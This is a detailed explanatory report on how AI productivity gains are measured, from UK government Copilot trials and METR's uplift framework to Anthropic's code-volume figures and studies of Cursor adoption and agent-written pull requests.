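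### Diaries and logs from office work

Office workers' estimates of the time they save shrink when someone asks follow-up questions. The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the cross-government trial and ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 300 returned usable diaries. For each task, users recorded how long it took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. They also said whether they had used Copilot's output, and whether they would have done the task at all without it. If either answer was no, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss.

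| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Counting unused output as lost time | Also counting extra tasks as lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
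| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When all the published task types are weighted by how often they appear in the diaries, the average saving falls from about an hour per task to a little under half an hour. The treatment of extra tasks is harsh because it assumes they are worthless, when an extra chart may well be useful. But the unadjusted figures are worse, because they count a 90-minute saving when someone spends half an hour on an image that nobody needs and that would have taken two hours by hand.

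With nearly five tasks per diary, the adjusted savings come to roughly two hours a week, or 24 minutes a day. This is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, since both depend on users' guesses.

The Department for Business and Trade checked some of those guesses by watching 11 people do set tasks, with or without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes on average, against 42 for the others, which fits the diaries. They took longer on data analysis (25 minutes against 21), although the diaries show a saving. They were almost eight minutes faster on slides, with worse results, although the adjusted diaries show no saving. The department concluded that bias had little effect on the diary figures, which seems too strong given that two of the four tasks didn't match the diaries and each group had two or three people.

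The Department for Work and Pensions did better by surveying 2,535 staff without licences alongside 1,716 Copilot users. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, so nobody had to imagine working without Copilot. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the evaluators estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. Before they adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate was 10 to 12 minutes. Some adjustment makes sense, because licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. But users described their initial interest after months with the tool, which may have affected their answers.

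The 19-minute figure matches the average of the separate estimates for the eight tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes, rather than their total. The estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day for someone who does all eight tasks, yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used logs from Microsoft's software, rather than users' estimates, to measure how 7,137 workers at 66 large firms spent their time. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the firms gave Copilot to about half of these workers, chosen at random. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the results do not strongly favor the product. The table shows weekly figures. Regular use means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and an asterisk marks effects too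 small to distinguish from zero.

| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Hours on email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Hours in blocks free of email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08* | +0.19* |
| Hours in Word | 1.63 | +0.11* | +0.24* |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03* | +0.07* |

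Access to Copilot saved people about 15 minutes of email time per working day. They replied to about as many email threads as before, so the saving did not come from neglecting colleagues. The estimated effect of regular use, a 31% cut in email time, is probably too high. The calculation treats occasional users as if Copilot saved them no time, so it attributes any time they did save to regular users.

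Logged time is also imperfect. An email session ends when the user has gone 15 minutes without opening another message, so the logs may not include time spent reading an inbox summary elsewhere. But the same rules applied to both groups, and opinions of Copilot could not influence the result.

These office trials tested versions of Copilot from late 2023 to early 2025. A newer version could save more time, but users surveyed about it would have the same difficulty estimating how long their work would have taken without it.

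### What became of the saved time

Regular users in the multi-firm experiment gained almost four hours a week of email-free time during the working day, in blocks of at least 30 minutes. The logs don't measure how well they used those hours. The logs also recorded no noticeable increase in completed documents, but documents edited by several colleagues, which normally took 12 days, took about 42 hours less when the main author had access to Copilot.

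Meetings did not get shorter, even though Teams was where people used Copilot most. Dillon and colleagues think coordination is the obstacle. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement, and the median worker had only one close colleague with a licence. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, suggests another possible explanation, which is that people may move more of their work into meetings if AI summaries make meetings more useful.

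Almost a quarter of the time saved on email fell outside normal working hours. Employees presumably welcome this, and some may stay longer in their jobs because of it. But a company that pays fixed salaries saves no money directly when employees spend less time on email in the evening. Multiplying those hours by a wage therefore overstates the company's direct savings.

At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who answered a question about their saved time said they had used it for other work. About 60% used some of it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned strategic work and training, and also lunchtime walks. That department found no robust evidence that time savings had made anyone more productive, although it had collected little data on the question. It also consulted six colleagues without Copilot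 as a comparison group, and they had not noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it.

Despite these results, Microsoft reports that nine of the 12 departments in the cross-government trial kept their Copilot licences and that the government has since expanded to 31,000. Of the trial's users, 82% told the Government Digital Service that they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. Employees can have good reasons to like a tool that barely changes what their employer gets. Discussing Danish research that found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours, Dillon and colleagues suggest that a less crowded inbox may be enough to make people keen on AI, even if their pay stays the same.

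## Why faster tasks add less value than the speed suggests

Even an exact measure of how much faster employees do a task with AI usually overstates the increase in the value of their work. The task is only part of the job, and when AI makes it faster, people do more of it, including work of little value.

### The part of the job that stays slow

AI can help a home inspector write reports, but the inspector still has to drive to the house and look round it, as Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic point out in a 2025 study of productivity. Suppose reports take 12 hours of a 40-hour week and AI halves that. The week's work now takes 34 hours, so the inspector is 40/34, or about 1.18, times as fast overall. In general, if a share s of the working time becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

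1/((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. The term 1 − s is the time that AI does not touch, and s/k is what remains of the rest. For the inspector, s = 0.3 and k = 2. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

A better tool helps less than its speed suggests. The inspector would be 1.37 times as fast overall if AI made report writing ten times as fast, and 1.43 times as fast if reports took no time at all. The 18% gain is spare capacity, and it becomes 18% more inspections only if enough people want their houses inspected.

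When different people handle different steps, the result can be worse than the formula suggests. Imagine a legal team whose drafters write ten contracts a week, which is also the most that its one senior lawyer can approve. If AI doubles the drafting speed, the team still finishes ten contracts a week because the lawyer can't approve more. The formula assumes that saved time can move to the slow steps, but here it can't unless the drafters take over some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company as engineers produced more code, and that employees now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

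### When people change what they do

The inspector in the example keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Often it makes sense to do more of whatever has become cheap, and then there are several ways to say how much AI has helped. In a note from May 2026, METR distinguishes three, which it calls types of uplift. Uplift on old tasks compares how long a typical day's work from before AI takes without AI and with it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work people choose now that they have AI. Value uplift is the factor by which the value of a day's work rises once people have rearranged their tasks. Under certain assumptions,

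uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks.

In METR's example, a software engineer spends eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

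The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. This is the bottleneck formula again, with s = 0.5 and k = 2. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50%. To put a figure on value, METR supposes that

value = √(documents × pull requests),

so that additional pull requests are worth less and less if the number of documents stays the same. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or by 41%.

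The three measures differ much more when AI has a larger effect. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer again spends half the day on each activity.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day, before and after | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Pull requests per day, before and after | 4 and 8 | 0.8 and 4 |
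| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value uplift | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The ordering follows from the engineer's choices. In the milder example, the engineer could use AI to finish the old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same, producing a third more of everything. If the engineer prefers a different mix, that mix must be worth at least as much, so value rises by at least 33%. Before AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in an eight-hour day. The engineer chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so those must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new day's work. The new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old one. Economists use the same argument to measure the cost of living when shoppers respond to price changes, and METR traces it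 to a 1924 paper by Konüs.

People who collect figures on time saved usually ask how long a piece of work would have taken without AI. But workers chose that work knowing they had AI, so the question measures uplift on new tasks, and even perfectly accurate answers overstate the gain in value. In METR's survey, technical workers reported a larger gain in speed than in value, which is consistent with this pattern.

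### When the ordering fails

For the inequality, *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that people divide their time to get the most value from it, which requires them to know where AI helps. It also assumes that doubling every kind of output doubles the value.

Neither assumption is safe. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents but not pull requests, and so spends six hours on documents and two on pull requests, producing six documents and four pull requests. That work would have taken ten hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 25%. Value rises by 22%, from 4 to √24. Both figures are below the 33% uplift on old tasks. Such mistakes are plausible, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it actually slowed them down.

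People may also have good reasons to use AI where it doesn't yet help, such as learning how it works. And an employee may be pursuing something other than value to the company, such as a high rank on a leaderboard of token use.

The assumption about doubling fails when the company has limited use for more output. A firm with a fixed number of customers may gain little from a third more documents and pull requests. Value can then rise by even less than the uplift on old tasks.

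### How well one task can replace another

Value uplift can exceed the bottleneck formula because more of a cheap task can partly make up for less of an expensive one. Economists describe how easily this happens with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0 the tasks are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other. At high values they are like butter and margarine. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the increase in output for someone who divides their time well as

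((1 − s) + s × k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)).

If σ is 0, this becomes the bottleneck formula. As σ approaches 1, it becomes k^s, and people spend the same share of their time on the task as before. The first column of results below applies the formula to the home inspector's figures, and the other two are Cunningham's.

| σ | Twice as fast on 30% of time before AI | Five times as fast on 10% of time before AI | Five times as fast on 10% of time after AI |
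|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 20.2% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% |

The inspector is near the top of the table because no number of reports can replace a visit to the house. The last two columns show why timing matters when a company measures how its employees spend their time. If tasks are good substitutes (σ = 2) and people spend 10% of their time on the faster task today, they spent only about 2% on it before AI. They shifted time to it because AI made it faster, and output rose by 8.7%. A manager who mistakes today's 10% for the share before AI will calculate a gain of 40%.

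Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that people would otherwise have left undone, such as fact checking, literature reviews and charts. He feels that AI lets him do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he thinks his true productivity gain is much smaller.

### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota. A Toyota driver who switches gets a nicer car, but the improvement is worth less to them than the old price difference, which they were never willing to pay. METR calls work that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Such work adds much less value than the time saving suggests.

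One of *Formal Uplift*'s authors started building personal apps once Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had made programming easier, but not enough to make the apps worth the effort. Cunningham and Whitfill argue that someone who built almost no apps before cannot have valued them highly compared with the effort, even though cutting months of work to minutes can feel like a huge gain.

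Suppose an app would take 200 hours to write by hand and takes one hour with AI. If someone is willing to spend one hour on it but was unwilling to spend 200, we can infer only that the app is worth between one and 200 hours of their time. If it is worth five, the gain is four hours, and counting 199 hours saved overstates the gain by a factor of about 50. Measuring uplift on old tasks understates it instead, counting no gain because the person wrote no apps before AI.

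Work that nobody did before AI can still be valuable, though. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had not assigned anyone to do this, presumably because it thought those years were worth more elsewhere. But four years of an engineer's time is worth a lot at a fast-growing company, and the fixes were probably still worth far more than the time the engineer spent supervising them. Anthropic also found, in a survey and usage study covering 132 of its engineers and researchers, that 8.6% of the tasks given to its coding agent were minor repairs and tidying that staff would typically put off. Each is worth little, but they may add up if they make later work easier.

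A company that wants to know how much of its AI-assisted work is of the Cadillac kind could ask employees which tasks they would still do without the tool. Cunningham also suggests an experiment that adds an artificial burden to each task, such as five minutes of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. If people drop a task rather than spend five more minutes on it, it wasn't worth much to them, however many hours it would have taken by hand.

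### A productivity estimate from chatbot conversations

The same problem affects estimates for whole economies. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut that by around 80%. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted the savings by working time and wages. They concluded that if the whole US economy adopted the models of late 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an additional 1.8% a year. Anthropic presents this as an exercise, not a forecast, since models will improve and adoption may be slower.

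METR restates the result as a total gain of roughly 17%. Claude's users regularly bring it tasks that make up about 11% of the economy's work, weighted by wages, and an 80% time saving makes a task five times as fast. The estimate combines these figures using Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up many small efficiency gains, to get 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177. Applying the theorem to such large savings amounts to assuming σ = 1. With the same inputs, the bottleneck formula gives 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5) ≈ 1.096, a gain of just under 10%.

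METR thinks the 17% is probably too high, even though the O*NET tasks describe jobs as they were before AI, which might suggest it is too low. The problem is that each O*NET entry covers many different tasks. One entry for secretaries, for example, includes invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on such documents, including one hour turning source material into memos. With Claude, the worker writes memos five times as fast and produces many more of them. The total is still ten hours, but three now go to memos and seven to everything else. The chat logs correctly show a fivefold speed-up. Applying it to all ten hours gives a saving of eight hours, but AI has saved only 48 minutes on the worker's old tasks, and the additional memos may or may not be worth having.

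Users also tend to bring Claude the tasks where it helps most, and the conversations don't include time spent checking or improving the result afterwards. Both push the estimate up further, as Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge.

Anthropic (2026) revised the calculation in January to allow for failed tasks and different values of σ. The ranges below cover use through the chatbot and through the programming interface that businesses build on.

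| Assumption | Added productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method (σ = 1) | 1.8 |
| Original method, allowing for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Tasks are complements (σ = 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Complements, allowing for failed tasks | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Tasks are substitutes (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 |

The estimate more than triples from the lowest assumption to the highest, with no change in how fast anyone works. Narrowing this range would take evidence on how people rearrange their work, rather than more precise task timings. METR's objection also applies to every row, because the revised method still rests on the assumption that AI speeds up everything within an O*NET entry equally.

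### Eight times as much code

The amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce has almost certainly risen faster than its value. *When AI builds itself* reports that they merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, so the choice of year before that hardly matters. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. The company says it does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad it, but calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

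In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for the total output of a researcher at Anthropic. He speaks for himself in this analysis, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He starts by assuming that

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Other work includes thinking, running experiments and writing. If researchers do as much of it as before and produce eight times as much code, their output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, which gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

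The uplift depends a good deal on that choice. It would be 4.3 with β at 0.7 and exactly 2 with β at one third. Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis would vary β.

How easily code substitutes for other work matters much less, because the eightfold figure already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend little time on it, so they must code extremely fast to produce that much code. If it is a good substitute, they code for most of the day and need a smaller speed-up to produce the same amount.

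| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The results are this close together partly by luck. Small changes in σ around 1 have no effect on the uplift when code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, and 8 is close to that.

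At σ = 0, where each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, the eightfold increase is impossible. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work, by giving it the half of the day they used to spend coding. Research and the code it needs would therefore also at most double. Kwa concludes that code and other work cannot be strict complements. But someone who is confident that research depends on a fixed amount of thinking per line of code can instead conclude that most of the additional code does nothing for research.

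Kwa considers several corrections for that possibility. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. If the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, researcher uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1 after the adjustment for low-stakes code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times over the next two quarters.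 He doesn't think the newer models are much wordier than their predecessors.

Programmers also do Cadillac tasks, writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Because coding with AI is fun, researchers may also write code that adds nothing. These effects are the hardest to estimate from outside the company, and they could grow as code gets easier to produce.

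After these adjustments, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than eight. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. But all of these figures assume that AI doesn't help with the rest of a researcher's work. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's starting estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

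Anthropic's employees gave a higher number. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks, but Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In April, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold gain was very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything. His low-confidence guess was 1.55.

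Faster researchers do not speed up the company's progress by the same factor either, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt suggests that the pace of AI research is roughly proportional to

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

With computing power unchanged, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 implies that research would be about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, but even if the first were 0.7, the highest value he considers plausible, research would be only 1.9 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's September safety documentation for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The company saw early signs of a possible acceleration, but its internal measures, many of which it keeps secret, did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

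## Software: from code volume to working products

Anthropic's eightfold increase is in merged code, and merging happens about halfway between a feature request and a customer benefiting from the feature. Software teams keep unusually detailed records of what happens after a merge, so researchers can check whether the additional code leads to working products or to repairs.

### The path of one change

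Suppose customers of an online shop ask for a way to save a full basket for later. A developer or an AI agent writes the code and saves it in one or more commits, or batches of edits. The developer then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to accept those commits into the shared code. Reviewers comment, ask for corrections and, once satisfied, merge the change into the shared code. The company releases the new version, and some customers use the feature. Other developers have to read, repair and extend the code for years. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert it by adding a commit that undoes it.

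| Step | Usual metrics | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Lines of code, commits | Whether anyone needed the code |
| Reviewed | Waiting time, number of reviews | Whether the reviewers understood the change |
| Merged | Merged pull requests, merge rate | Size and importance of each change; faults the reviewers overlooked |
| Released | Release frequency, lead time | Whether the release contains anything customers want |
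| Running | Change fail rate, recovery time | Total number of failures; bugs that annoy customers but can wait |
| Used | Active users of the feature | Whether customers would have bought as much without it |
| Maintained | Reverts, follow-up commits, complexity | Costs that arise after the measurement ends |

Many companies take their release metrics from DORA, a Google Cloud research group that has surveyed software teams for over a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines lead time as the time from committing a change to running it in production, where customers use it. This excludes the time the developer spends writing the code before committing it. Suppose AI cuts the writing of the basket feature from four days to one, but a longer queue for review raises lead time from one day to two. The metric gets worse even though customers get the feature in three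 days instead of five.

The change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair or reversal, can improve even when customers experience more failures. A team with 100 releases a month and a 5% fail rate has five failures. If AI helps it make 200 releases a month with a 4% fail rate, it has eight.

### Early gains in finished tasks

Cui and co-authors ran the first large field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm, when AI tools mostly suggested the next few lines of code. They found that developers with such a tool completed about 26% more tasks. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by He, Miller and colleagues (2025), puts the gains in field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and Cisco between 22% and 36%. Gains in small controlled experiments on set tasks ranged from 21% to 56%.

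Most of the whole-project studies that He and colleagues review found smaller gains, and none of the studies was a randomized trial. One estimated that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, raised the number of accepted pull requests by 6.5%. Another found that a move to 30% AI-written code was associated with 2.4% more commits per quarter. An exception, which compared software packages in two programming languages, attributed a 17.8% increase in releases to Copilot, although the researchers did not know which packages' developers used it.

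The bottleneck formula predicts that gains will shrink somewhat between the task and the project, since a project also needs discussion, review and testing. But these studies differ in their tools, measures and methods, so the gap between 26% and 6.5% is not a reliable estimate of how much is lost. They also tested older tools, and a 26% gain from a tool that completes a line is little evidence of what to expect from agents that write a whole feature and open the pull request themselves.

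### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

He et al. studied a later generation of tools. They searched GitHub, a website where developers store and review code, for projects containing a configuration file for the AI code editor Cursor, and took the file's first appearance as the date of adoption. They found 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had developed similarly over the preceding six months but never adopted it, and compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

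| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%* |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +30.3% |
| Density of duplicated lines | +7.0%* |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero. The averages combine months with very different results. In the first month, commits rose by 55% and lines added nearly quadrupled. In the second month, commits were up by only 14.5%, and after that He and colleagues found no significant gain in speed. The increases in warnings and complexity persisted. A company that counted commits in a two-month pilot would have measured only the period when Cursor increased output.

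One explanation for the slowdown is technical debt, the future work that hasty or tangled code creates. He and colleagues tested this with a second model of how complexity in one month affects the lines added in the next. The model estimates that a 42% rise in complexity reduces later output by about 22%, and that adopting Cursor nearly triples output if complexity stays constant. Debt can therefore explain only part of the lost speed, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

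The researchers suspect that many developers were excited by Cursor at first, then became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing the Cursor configuration file. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people also tend to edit such files when they are working hard on a project.

Most of the additional complexity came with the additional code. After He and colleagues controlled for the size of the codebase, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity fell from 42% to 9%. A larger program is harder to maintain, but it may also do more for its users. Only the 9% is evidence that projects with Cursor ended up with more complex code for their size.

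The median project also had just three contributors. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures what Cursor added to normal practice at the time, which may be less than the full effect of AI.

### What happened to changes written by agents

Agents often open pull requests under their own names, which lets researchers follow each change separately. Kraishan (2026, *Not All Agents Are Equal*) analyzed 37,623 pull requests from public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025, most of them opened by five commercial agents. The 4,027 opened by humans came from projects where agents also worked. Kraishan tracked 26,283 merged changes for 90 days after merging.

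The last column below combines the two before it to give the approximate share of all pull requests that reviewers merged and nobody reverted within 90 days.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Share of merged changes reverted | Merged and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 78% |
| Human | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 58% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 53% |
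| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 46% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 38% |

Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones, and Devin's more often than either. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. The agents differ more from one another than they do as a group from humans, so an average for "AI code" would mislead a company choosing an agent. Codex would also dominate any such average because it opened almost two-thirds of the agents' pull requests.

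Kraishan searched the code for security smells, which are patterns that often signal a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into a program. He found them in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Again the agents differed, from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's figure is probably high partly because its pull requests were larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for humans. But its rate per line was also slightly above the human rate.

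On maintenance, Kraishan concludes that "the feared debt has not materialized on these measures within this window". No agent's changes needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human changes did. Claude Code's changes needed the fewest, with a median of 0.5 per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for human changes.

That last comparison is much weaker than it looks. If a change of 500 lines and a change of 50 lines each need three follow-up commits, they score 0.6 and 6, so the difference in size could produce nearly the whole gap. Kraishan also counted follow-up commits only for the file that each pull request changed most, but divided by the lines changed in all its files, which makes large changes look even better. The raw counts are a safer guide, and they support the broad conclusion but not Claude Code's first place. By those counts, files that Copilot had changed needed somewhat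 less further work than files that humans had changed, while Cursor, Claude Code and Codex were all close to the human level.

The revert figures are also rough. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the same file. This method misses bad code that someone rewrote without mentioning it in the commit message, and it may count reverts of somebody else's change.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also supports the same conclusion. The study examined 9,428 agent-written pull requests in 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. It compared 2,275 merged agent changes with the same number of human ones to see which had introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

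Merge rates also depend on which pull requests a study counts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that reviewers merged 69% of Copilot's pull requests, against 43% in Kraishan's study. They counted only pull requests that had been merged or rejected, whereas Kraishan also included those still open. They also studied different projects over a longer period. A supplier that quotes a merge rate should say whether it includes open pull requests.

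Neither study randomly assigned who wrote each change. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured work, and Kraishan suggests that people give agents bounded, well-specified tasks. Codex's low revert rate may therefore be partly due to easier tasks. Reviewers had also filtered out many of the weaker changes before anyone could revert them.

### Why the debt appears in one study and not another

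He et al. found greater complexity in projects, while Kraishan found that individual agent changes were about as durable as human ones. Both studies include Cursor, and in Kraishan's data its changes were reverted about as often as human changes and had the fewest security smells. Both findings can be right, because He et al. measured whole projects and Kraishan measured the average change.

A hypothetical project merges 100 human changes a month and later reverts 11.5% of them, or about 12. It then adds 150 agent changes a month and reverts 6.1% of those, or about nine. The overall revert rate falls from 11.5% to about 8%, but the developers now have about 21 failed changes to deal with each month instead of 12. Whether the project is better off depends on the value of the other 141 agent changes, which neither study measures.

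The studies also use different comparison groups. Kraishan compares agents with humans in the same projects, while He et al. compare whole projects that adopted Cursor with others that never did. If agents make a program harder to understand, the people working on it will also make more mistakes. That would make agents look better in Kraishan's comparison, because the human results would be worse too. The comparison by He et al. can detect this damage, but anything else that changed when a team adopted Cursor, such as a decision to rebuild the product quickly, would look like an effect of the tool.

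Kraishan's 90-day window is long enough to catch a change that breaks something, but tangled code may do no harm until somebody has to modify it. A shop's payment module could run smoothly for a year and then take three weeks instead of three days to adapt to a new currency. In their study, He and colleagues measured complexity directly instead of waiting for such delays, but their estimates extend only to about six months after adoption. Complexity is itself a proxy for the effort future changes will require, and developers may need less effort as agents get better at cleaning up code.

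Kraishan's results are somewhat reassuring for companies deciding whether to accept agents' pull requests, but the totals in the Cursor study are more relevant to companies that expect to triple their output.

### When review becomes the slow step

Reviewing a pull request takes time even when it is rejected. By Kraishan's figures, it takes about 148 pull requests from humans, 129 from Codex or 265 from Copilot to produce 100 changes that get merged and stay merged. A company that counts only merged changes leaves out the time spent reviewing the rejected ones.

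Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews and four bot reviews each. Claude Code's waited a median of 12.6 hours for the first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents, probably because they were so large. Kraishan concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. This is plausible, but the data don't quite establish it, because they contain no reviews of human pull requests, cover only 5% of Codex's pull requests, and don't show whether waiting times grew as agents became more common.

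Company records from 2026 fit the idea better. CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically tests and builds code, analyzed more than 22 million runs of its customers' systems from August. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that activity on feature branches, where developers prepare changes separately, had grown by 40% since the first quarter. Activity on the main branch, where those changes are merged, had grown by only 17%, and the median main-branch process still ran about 1.7 times a day.

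Fewer broken builds did not solve the problem. Success rates on the main branch had recovered from a five-year low and developers were fixing failures sooner, yet most teams were not delivering faster. CircleCI suggests that they use AI to start more work than they can finish. The cost of this follows from Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

average time per change = changes in progress / changes finished per week

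A team that has 30 changes in progress and finishes 15 a week takes two weeks on average to finish each one. If agents raise the number in progress to 60 and the team still finishes 15 a week, the average rises to four weeks, so customers wait longer even though developers look busier.

However, the gap between branches doesn't prove that review is holding changes up. Some unfinished branches may be experiments that developers never meant to merge, and trying three versions of a feature to keep one is sensible when code takes little effort to write. There are also large differences around the averages. The busiest 5% of main-branch processes ran 10.4 times as often as the median process, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier, so some teams are getting much more of their work into the main branch.

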